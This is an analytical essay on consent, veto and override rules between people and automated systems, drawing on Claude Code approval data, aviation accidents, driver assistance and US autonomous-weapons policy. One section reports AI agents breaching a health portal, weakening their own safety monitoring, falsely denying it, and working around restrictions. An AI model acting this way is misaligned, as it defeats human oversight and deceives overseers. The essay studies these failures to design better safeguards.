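Developers of AI agents have far larger records of people giving or refusing consent than any laboratory. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

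A 97% approval rate is not enough to tell whether people are reviewing requests carefully, because careful people would also approve that many if nearly every request were sound. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. A careful user rejects those 20 and another 280 that are merely unhelpful, while a careless user rejects 300 unhelpful requests and approves all 20 dangerous ones. Both have approved 97%. Rejected plans are also weak evidence of careful review, since a programmer may turn down a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

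Habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of its turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

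Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. Experienced users have in effect moved from a consent rule to management by exception. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that at least some users were following the work.

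The figures don't measure whether those users would catch a dangerous action. They come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the increase may come from users taking a while to change that setting.

To test what approvers miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses an AI model to classify each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

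This is the most direct measurement of poor consent to an AI agent's actions, and in the three-rule model it corresponds to a very low *c* for needless actions. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a wrong approval. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Those who saw more than 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of the requests with its automated check. Even if careful engineers working on their own systems caught dangerous commands five times as often, they would still miss about a third of them.

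### Clearer requests, and fewer of them

Because the pilots mainly missed what they did not expect, a consent screen should list everything the action will change and mark any change the approver did not ask for. Making the information available is not enough. In a simulator study Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page containing an error still missed it because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

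There is some evidence that better context helps machine reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the check more information, such as whether the code was going to a public or private place. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the check caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. People might benefit from more context too, but they need time to read it.

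Like the other evidence on the screen, the list of changes should come from a source other than the agent. If the agent proposed a plan that would cancel the backups, it presumably failed to detect that effect or failed to classify it as unacceptable, so its own list may omit it.

When a supervisor has a veto, Dekker and Woods propose that the system continuously report how hard it is working to keep the situation under control, so that the supervisor can look into a problem before it becomes urgent. Olson describes what can happen without such reports. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost an engine at high altitude near San Francisco, and the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, which the crew could not easily see. When they switched the autopilot off, they were surprised by how much force they needed, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered. Dekker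 and Woods did not test their proposal, and continuous reports from several systems would themselves take up a supervisor's attention.

The software industry now prefers to ask users for permission less often, partly because users had already begun to limit the requests themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing permission, and many of these permissions allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If people are asked for consent too often, they may therefore turn off the requests, and actions will go ahead without their consent.

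In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on several plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, so some may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

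Asking for consent less often does not by itself make the remaining answers good, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Too few requests can also do harm, because people monitor badly when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded. The main benefit of asking less often is that the organisation can use the time saved to check the few actions that matter properly. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

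### Making the approver think

A policy can require approvers to give a reason before the action proceeds. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Typing a reason forces a pause, and in the experiments that Hou and colleagues review, people followed an AI less blindly when they had enough time to decide. But the test-track drivers kept their hands on the wheel as required and still crashed, and a tired engineer can type "looks fine" forty times a night without considering the requests.

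A better question is one that nobody can answer without checking, such as "Which wards are giving out medicines now?" If there is time, the engineer could also record their own view of the alarm before seeing the software's recommendation. This would preserve the independent judgment that made people useful in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Either step may take too long if the consent window is one minute.

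Planted test cases measure how often people catch dangerous requests, which approval rates alone do not. Anthropic's testers could safely approve the dangerous text because the software never ran it, and a hospital would need the same protection. The hospital should also run its tests on quiet days, since a false request during a real attack could delay a genuine request.

An individual engineer's results will be unreliable. If the hospital tests an engineer once a month, someone who catches only 70% of bad requests still has a one-in-four chance of catching at least ten out of twelve in a year. The hospital should therefore combine the whole team's results and use them to decide whether to keep its consent rule. Planted tests may also keep people alert by making bad requests less rare, but Anthropic used them to measure its testers, not to train them.

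**Drills** have better support. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment with paramedics in a simulated cardiac emergency. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but they communicated less well, remembered less of the case and performed worse overall. A team should therefore rehearse the check until the night manager automatically phones the ward before approving.

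Practice is important because instruction alone can fail, as it did on the test track. Olson adds that pilots who have learned a procedure may be unable to recall it in flight, especially if they seldom use it. The Straits Times reports that airlines teach pilots how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally. But Dekker and Woods doubt that any amount of training can remove the double bind, because an early veto will always be based on less evidence than a later one.

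### A second reviewer

Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002) say that monitoring and cross-checking by airline crews may be "the last line of defense" against an error. Software companies have begun to copy the practice. The Straits Times reports that Amazon requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague's approval for changes made with AI. Neither source measures how many errors the second person catches.

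Anthropic's experiment makes an estimate possible for one pairing, a person and an automated check. The published totals give these results for the 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the human reviewers and the automated check would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 143 for the reviewers alone and 937 for the check alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the reviewers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They caught only 6, so some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise.

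An organisation that already has a good automated check should therefore not assume that having one more person click "approve" adds much. A ward nurse who knows which patients are due for medicine would add more, because the nurse could catch an error that two network engineers would both approve. The nurse should answer before learning what the engineers decided, because people may check less carefully when they know a colleague has already approved.

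### Rejecting correct advice

An approver can also refuse a necessary action. Research cited by Hou and colleagues found that stress can lead people to reject correct solutions or delay decisions. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people often stay in a building when a fire alarm sounds, and sometimes walk past a nearby emergency exit to leave by the familiar entrance. In the fact-checking experiment, people lost accuracy by overruling the AI when its confidence was high.

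Even skilled people can make many of these mistakes. Suppose the hospital's software asks staff to approve 1,000 disconnections, of which 900 are necessary and 100 are needless, and the staff answer every request and judge nine out of ten of each kind correctly. They refuse 90 of the needless disconnections but also 90 of the necessary ones, so half of their refusals are mistakes.

Remedies for automation bias can make this worse. After a series of planted tests, the staff might stop 98 of the needless disconnections instead of 90, but also 180 of the necessary ones instead of 90. For a file server, where a needless disconnection does 500 units of harm and a missed one does 100, the added suspicion would prevent 4,000 units of harm but cause 9,000, leaving the hospital worse off. For the medication server, where a needless disconnection does 2,000 units of harm, it would prevent 16,000 and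 cause the same 9,000, so the hospital would benefit.

A wrong refusal is also more serious in an emergency than in ordinary work because there may be no time to reverse it. An office manager who wrongly turns down a purchase can approve it the next day, but if a controller wrongly refuses to cut off a district, the line may fail within five minutes, and approving the cutoff then won't restore it. Refusing can still feel cautious, particularly to someone who expects to be blamed for whatever they approve.

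Drills and planted tests should therefore include proposals that look strange but are correct, and the organisation should count how many of them its people refuse. It can also require extra effort for whichever answer would do more harm if wrong. For example, the hospital might require a reason from anyone who approves disconnecting the medication server, and from anyone who refuses to let the software isolate an infected laptop.

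## When the system overrides a person

Some organisations let a system overrule people, because people sometimes refuse a necessary action or order a dangerous one. In a *machine override*, a system blocks a person's instruction or acts against it. In a *human override*, a person stops or reverses what the system is doing.

A machine override is authorised if the organisation decided beforehand that the system should prevail. Suppose a grid controller orders a line back into service while a repair crew is working on it, and the company's software blocks the command. The company has to justify giving the software that power, and decide whether the controller can bypass the block if the software is wrong.

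In other cases the system only makes a recommendation, but nobody can realistically refuse it. The controller may have two seconds to answer, no evidence except the system's own, or a manager who punishes every refusal. Automation bias can have the same effect. The log then records a human decision, although the system effectively made it. The company must either give the controller the means to refuse, or admit that the system decides and test it as strictly as any other system that acts alone.

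An override is unauthorised if nobody gave the system the authority to make it, as when an AI agent works around a restriction. Rewriting the policy won't solve this, because the agent has already acted outside the existing one. The organisation needs to know how soon it would notice the override and whether it could stop the agent.

### Blocking a lane change

In Inagaki and Sheridan's braking case, the driver fails to act. They also consider a driver who is about to do the wrong thing by moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The computer infers the driver's intention, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks the lane. If the lane looks unsafe, the computer can sound a warning or intervene in the steering.

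Under *soft protection*, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still change lanes by turning it harder. Under *hard protection*, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while.

Let A mean that the driver is about to change lanes and U that the lane is unsafe, with the computer's verdicts again in quotation marks. P(BO|warning) is the probability that a driver who hears the warning breaks off the lane change. The probability of preventing a collision is then:

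- with a warning, P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)
- with soft protection, P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)
- with hard protection, P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Suppose the first two factors are 0.9 and 0.95, and that 60% of drivers abandon the lane change after a warning and 80% do when the wheel stiffens (soft protection). In 1,000 dangerous lane changes, a warning would prevent 513 collisions, soft protection 684 and hard protection 855.

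When the lane is safe, all three designs intervene by mistake with the same probability, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). A mistaken warning is only annoying, and a driver can push through mistaken soft protection, but mistaken hard protection blocks a safe lane change. Suppose the computer misjudges 2% of safe lanes, and drivers make 100,000 safe lane changes for every 1,000 dangerous ones. It then intervenes wrongly 1,800 times. If drivers always push through mistaken soft protection, hard protection prevents 171 more collisions but blocks 1,800 safe lane changes. Hard protection is better only if the average wrong block does less than about a tenth as much harm as a collision. That is plausible when the driver just stays behind a lorry for longer, but a driver who is blocked from swerving around a stopped car could be killed.

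Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily reduce these mistakes. Engineers tend to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers, and no single threshold suits drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk. The computer also has to infer the driver's intention early, so it will sometimes guard against a lane change the driver isn't planning. In those cases, silently stiffening the wheel has an advantage over a warning, because drivers who aren't turning it may not notice.

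Drivers judge these systems by more than accident prevention. In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared the designs in a driving simulator. According to Inagaki and Sheridan, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake themselves. They were more reluctant to accept hard protection that stopped them from changing lanes, although it prevented accidents that warnings did not. The simulated computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver, so the reluctance can't have come from being blocked by mistake. A real system that makes mistakes would probably meet more resistance.

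Inagaki and colleagues also found that drivers accepted intervention as long as it could not surprise them, which suggests that explaining it beforehand may help.

*Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) similarly sees no serious objection to letting a machine act when a person is unable to, but considers it controversial to let a machine prevent people from doing what they want. It also finds that hard protection can surprise the driver, while soft protection lets a driver with a false belief cancel a correct intervention. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) likewise concludes from a simulator study that mistaken reasoning under uncertainty can make soft protection less effective.

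The guidelines of Japan's government-backed Advanced Safety Vehicle project require a system to let the driver override it and to hand over control smoothly when a situation is beyond its range (Inagaki, 2011, *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*). Regulators also feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the car could avoid every collision, so manufacturers designed automatic brakes to make crashes less severe rather than to prevent them.

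Inagaki questions whether this fear applies to emergency functions, because drivers seldom see the automatic brakes work and can't do anything useful with the few seconds the brakes save them. This argument is convincing for the emergency itself, but a driver who trusts the brakes might still follow other cars too closely for the whole journey.

### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force lets a computer override fighter pilots in one narrow situation, when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Since 2014 its F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up immediately. It compares this path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

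Two markers on the pilot's display move together as that moment approaches. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick, and regains control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft for the student to recover, but it was the system that pulled the student's aircraft up. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots and at least ten F-16s.

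A count of rescues does not include the times the system intervened needlessly. The developers took that risk seriously because pilots switch off equipment that gets in their way. They ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above avoiding collisions, and made the system wait until almost the last moment to intervene. The system also has an easier task than the computer that guards against lane changes. Drivers often have a good reason to change lanes, but pilots almost never want to fly into the ground, so overriding what they are doing rarely goes against what they want.

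### Two orders over Überlingen

Deciding who prevails is harder when a person and a machine give someone opposite orders. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft at 36,000 feet were approaching the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. Both had TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

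A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague was resting, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years, so he was covering two workstations and paying more attention to a delayed airliner. Technicians had switched off the visual collision alert and the main telephone system for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators, gives this sequence, in universal time:

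| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an order to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | The pilot starts down as TCAS calls "climb, climb" | TCAS calls "descend, descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | The pilot starts down |
| 21:34:59 | The copilot points out the call to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
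| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent, and the pilot complies |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not notice the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS calls for a faster climb, and the copilot points this out | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed only the controller. The Boeing's pilots did what TCAS required and died because the other crew did the opposite of what it told them. TCAS could reverse its instructions in some conflicts, but this one did not meet the conditions, which include a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction.

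The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights, but at night they could not judge its height or path. The controller also told them it was to their right, when it was to their left. He believed his order had solved the problem and went back to the delayed airliner. He did not know TCAS had given the crew an instruction, because TCAS did not send its instructions to controllers.

### How the rule on precedence changed

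The Tupolev's captain had no clear rule on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The flight procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, described TCAS as an aid and left pilots "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. ICAO's warning against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to TCAS was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Its 1997 training guidance, which ICAO (2002) later repeated to its member states, stated more clearly that pilots should follow TCAS if its instructions conflicted with a controller's.

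The Tupolev's manual said that keeping watch and carrying out controllers' instructions were the most important ways to avoid a collision, and that TCAS was an additional tool. But it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to those TCAS called for. The crew had 36 seconds to resolve this contradiction, and they had never practised with TCAS in a simulator.

The problem had already appeared on 31 January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS and a crew manoeuvred against the TCAS instruction. The investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) presents the new rules mainly as a response to the Japanese case.

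Under ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003), pilots must follow TCAS instructions even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to a TCAS instruction. They must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows and promptly return to the controller's instruction once the conflict ends. Warnings about a stall, sudden wind changes or the ground take precedence over TCAS.

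The new text still leaves pilots "full authority" to choose the best course of action, although BFU criticised this wording in the old rules. BFU accepted that pilots should in principle make the final decision, but argued that they have no better basis for it than TCAS. Pilots may know that following TCAS would stall the aircraft, but they seldom know enough about the other aircraft to reject the instruction. ICAO largely acknowledged this by making compliance a duty with a narrow exception.

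Crews do not reliably follow TCAS instructions, even though the rule is clear. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a 2021 study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in which crews responded correctly to 58.7% of instructions. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), also cites Eurocontrol but reports that crews followed 38% correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%. These figures are hard to reconcile, but even at 58.7%, crews responded incorrectly to about four in ten instructions.

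Airbus now offers an autopilot function that can fly the manoeuvre. The crew can take over at any time, but Airbus reports that crews on A350 and A380 aircraft left the autopilot on in 91% of cases. This is good evidence that pilots accept the function, though it does not measure how well the function flies the manoeuvre. On these aircraft, TCAS has in effect gone from advising pilots to acting for them unless they take over.

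### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing allowed an automated system on the 737 MAX to override pilots but did not prepare them for it. Boeing added the system, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail.

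The original version of MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling back on the column, which stops other automatic nose-down movements of the stabiliser on a 737, did not stop MCAS. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

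On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than twenty times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain repeatedly brought the nose back up, but after he handed over to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely because a third pilot in the cockpit suggested switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. Both crews could cancel the override this way, but nobody had told them about MCAS.

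Pilots knew more by 10 March 2019, when MCAS acted on another faulty reading aboard an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The means of cancelling an override therefore has to work in the conditions that the override creates.

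The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alerts that a failed sensor can set off. Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the column.

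### AI agents that exceed their instructions

In 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed overrides that nobody had authorised. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian government health portal. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

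Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These are the companies' own accounts, and they cover only what the companies noticed. They don't establish why the agents acted as they did. An agent with no hostile aim can still override people if it gives more weight to finishing a task than to the limits on how to do it. A policy therefore has to specify which takes priority.

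Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that follows the code could still refuse a person's instruction. Such a refusal does not override the person if they remain free to do the job another way.

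When Microsoft published the draft, it had not used the document in training, so nobody yet knows how well models would follow it. A written rule also can't be the only safeguard, because a model that ignores other restrictions may ignore this one. People need a way to stop the model without its cooperation.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff can test this limit, which makes it useful, but the clock starts only when somebody gives the order, so a fast halt is of little use if detection takes weeks. The Australian breach happened in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. Even after the order, an agent that runs one command per second could run another 35 commands, and stopping its output does not reverse what it has already done.

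Halting an agent halfway through a job can also cause damage, for example by leaving a hospital's database half repaired. Engineers should therefore decide beforehand how to stop each kind of job safely, and have a separate program carry out those steps. If the agent could delay a halt until it judged stopping safe, it could veto its own shutdown.

### Who should have the last word

An undated FlightGlobal editorial argues that "the captain is still the captain", and that computers and crew alike report to the captain. It says most pilots will correct a first officer's mistake, but few seem willing to act as decisively against a computer, and it recommends repeated training. The 737 MAX supports the case for the captain's authority, because the software could not detect that its sensor was wrong, while a crew could compare other instruments. A software flaw can also affect every aircraft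 that carries the software.

The collision over Überlingen supports giving the system precedence over a person. TCAS had better information than the controller or the captain, and it had coordinated its instructions with the other aircraft. The captain made the other crew's correct response dangerous by choosing a different manoeuvre. The F-16 case over Arizona also supports giving the system precedence, because nobody on board could make a decision.

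A rule for who prevails matters only when the person and the system disagree, so their overall accuracy is not enough to decide it. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and a controller 98%, and that their mistakes are independent. In 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, they disagree 296 times. The system is right in 198 of those cases and the controller in 98, so the system is wrong in about a third of them despite having half the controller's error rate. The controller should therefore prevail if wrongly blocking the controller does more than about twice as much harm as wrongly letting the controller proceed.

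Letting an automated function override a person is easiest to defend when the function has a few fixed actions and the person has too little time to act or no better evidence. The organisation also needs to have tested the function with failed sensors and measured how often it intervenes needlessly. The Air Force's system comes close to this standard. The original MCAS had a narrow task, but Boeing had not tested it properly against a realistic sensor failure. A general-purpose AI agent can take too many different actions for anyone to test them all, so it should not have authority to override people across its whole range of work.

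A machine can take precedence for a few seconds while people keep the final say over the function. Pilots can cancel an automatic pull-up, and the Air Force can remove the system from its aircraft. With an AI agent, an authorised person's order to stop should always prevail, since a needless halt usually does less harm than letting a misbehaving agent continue. If a halt would be dangerous, as it might be when an agent controls a patient's ventilator, a simpler device should be ready to take over.

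### What an override rule must state

A rule must first define the scope of the override, including which directives the system may block, what evidence it needs and how often it may act. The original MCAS could activate repeatedly with no effective limit. The rule should also rank every authority that might give a conflicting order, as ICAO now does for ground warnings, TCAS and controllers.

People need to learn in training that the system can override them, and they need to be told when it does. Anyone else whose decisions depend on the override also needs to know. The Zurich controller did not notice the radio message about the Boeing's descent, and his radar did not show the descent until eight seconds before the collision. BFU therefore recommended developing a way for TCAS to send its instructions to controllers automatically.

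The rule must also explain how to cancel the override. Cancelling should take one simple movement, and crews should practise it in the worst conditions the override could create. If the organisation chooses hard protection, it should specify how long the block lasts and who can lift it.

Finally, the rule must specify **how control returns**. When an aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from the traffic that the manoeuvre affects. Under the rules BFU quotes, the controller becomes responsible again only after acknowledging the crew's report that they have resumed their cleared path, or after the crew accepts a new one. Without a step like this, the controller and crew could each assume that the other was in charge.

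The grid company could write the following rule for the controller who orders a line back into service during repairs:

| Part of the rule | What the company decides |
|---|---|
| Scope | The system may refuse to switch on a line while a repair crew has it signed out, but may not switch anything else in response |
| Notice | The controller, the duty manager and the crew's leader receive the reason immediately |
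| How to cancel | The crew's leader confirms by telephone that everyone is clear, and the controller and duty manager then lift the block together |
| How control returns | The controller must give a new order, because the system deletes the old one |

The controller can't lift the block alone, so for them the protection is hard. The block is justified because a wrong refusal usually leaves some homes without power for a little longer, while switching on the line too early could kill the crew. But a crew might go home without signing the line back in, and the line might supply a hospital whose generator is failing. The rule should therefore name a second person who can confirm that the crew has left, and the company should practise reaching that person at night.

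## Military rules on human judgment and the use of force

For decades, armed forces have let machines decide when to shoot. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without anyone pulling a trigger. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has governed how much judgment people must keep over such weapons. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers the design, testing and use of armed systems, but not cyber operations, mines or unarmed vehicles. It does not ban any class of weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, contrary to some news reports.

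### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by whether a person selects the target. With a *semi-autonomous* weapon, an operator selects a single target or a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. The weapon may still find possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input. It is *operator-supervised* if an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

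An operator who selects a formation of twenty tanks consents once to twenty attacks. But the operator cannot select "all tanks of this model", because under the directive a type of target is not a particular group. A weapon that searches for every tank of one model is therefore autonomous.

Semi-autonomous weapons roughly follow a consent rule, since they attack only targets an operator has chosen. Operator supervision is looser than a veto rule, because the operator only has to be able to stop the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The first shot may therefore come without warning.

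### Which weapons need senior approval

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for research must also give the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition must also give the second.

The officials check that the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, the weapon must stop the attack or ask the operator for further input. The officials also check the plans for testing it against realistic enemy countermeasures and, later, the test results. If changes to the software, mission, targets or surroundings take the weapon outside what the officials approved, it needs a new review.

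The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review. The table applies its rules to some examples.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision | No | It defends a crew against an attack that leaves little time |
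| The same gun on a deployed vessel without a crew | No | It defends an uncrewed vessel, and an operator supervises it |
| A jammer that picks out drones and disables them by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| The ship's gun, set to fire at people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only equipment as targets |
| A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks those it finds | Yes | It is autonomous and not defensive |

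The defensive exemptions, like automatic load shedding, exist because the task is narrow and there is too little time to get consent. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defense act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver.

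### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive chiefly requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require a person to approve each attack or control the weapon by hand. A captain could therefore exercise judgment by ordering a gun into automatic mode an hour before it fires.

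The main argument for this wording is that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while planners may study a building for days before an attack. If the rule required consent to every shot, the ship's gun would often fire too late. An enemy could also disable a weapon by jamming its link to the person who must approve the attack.

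Failing to fire can also kill people. The directive allows for this in its definition of failure, which states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. In the three-rule model, the loss from a missed action (L) can be as large as the loss from a needless one (F).

The main argument against the wording is that compliance is hard to check. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. An auditor can find out whether a hospital's duty engineer approved a disconnection within two minutes, but cannot tell what counts as "appropriate" without another document that defines it for that weapon. Defenders can reply that training, tactics and rules of engagement define it, but outsiders often cannot read the relevant documents, so the public has to trust that they are strict enough.

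When software recommends targets, an officer can formally select one without checking it. An officer who approves the fortieth target on a list compiled by an AI may have had no time to check it, or may have trusted the list because the first thirty-nine looked right. The missile that strikes the target is still semi-autonomous, because the officer formally selected the target.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that people still apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, even though the software that commands them increasingly makes the decisions. It proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would bring more systems under senior review, but not the software in the example, because an officer still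 approves each target.

### Missile defence and the Patriot shootdowns

In air and missile defence, commanders delegate authority in layers. Rules of engagement state when a crew may use force at all. A commander then sets a weapons control status:

- Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
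- Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

The crew's orders determine whether the US Army's Patriot missile system runs in semi-automatic or automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, it recommends a launch and waits for an operator. In automatic mode, it fires at targets that meet preset criteria unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft despite having the power to hold fire. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and had received no valid identification signal from it. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen.

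The Army then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. On 2 April a tactical director, the officer who supervises engagements, ordered launchers from standby to ready. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which draws on a 2017 study by the engineering psychologist John Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, but making the launchers ready automatically triggered an engagement. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

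The people who fired on the Tornado could have refused, but they had no evidence that the system was wrong. In the F/A-18 case, the safeguard failed because one command both prepared the launchers and released them to fire, so the officer gave consent without realising it. A safer design would have required a separate, clearly labelled command to fire.

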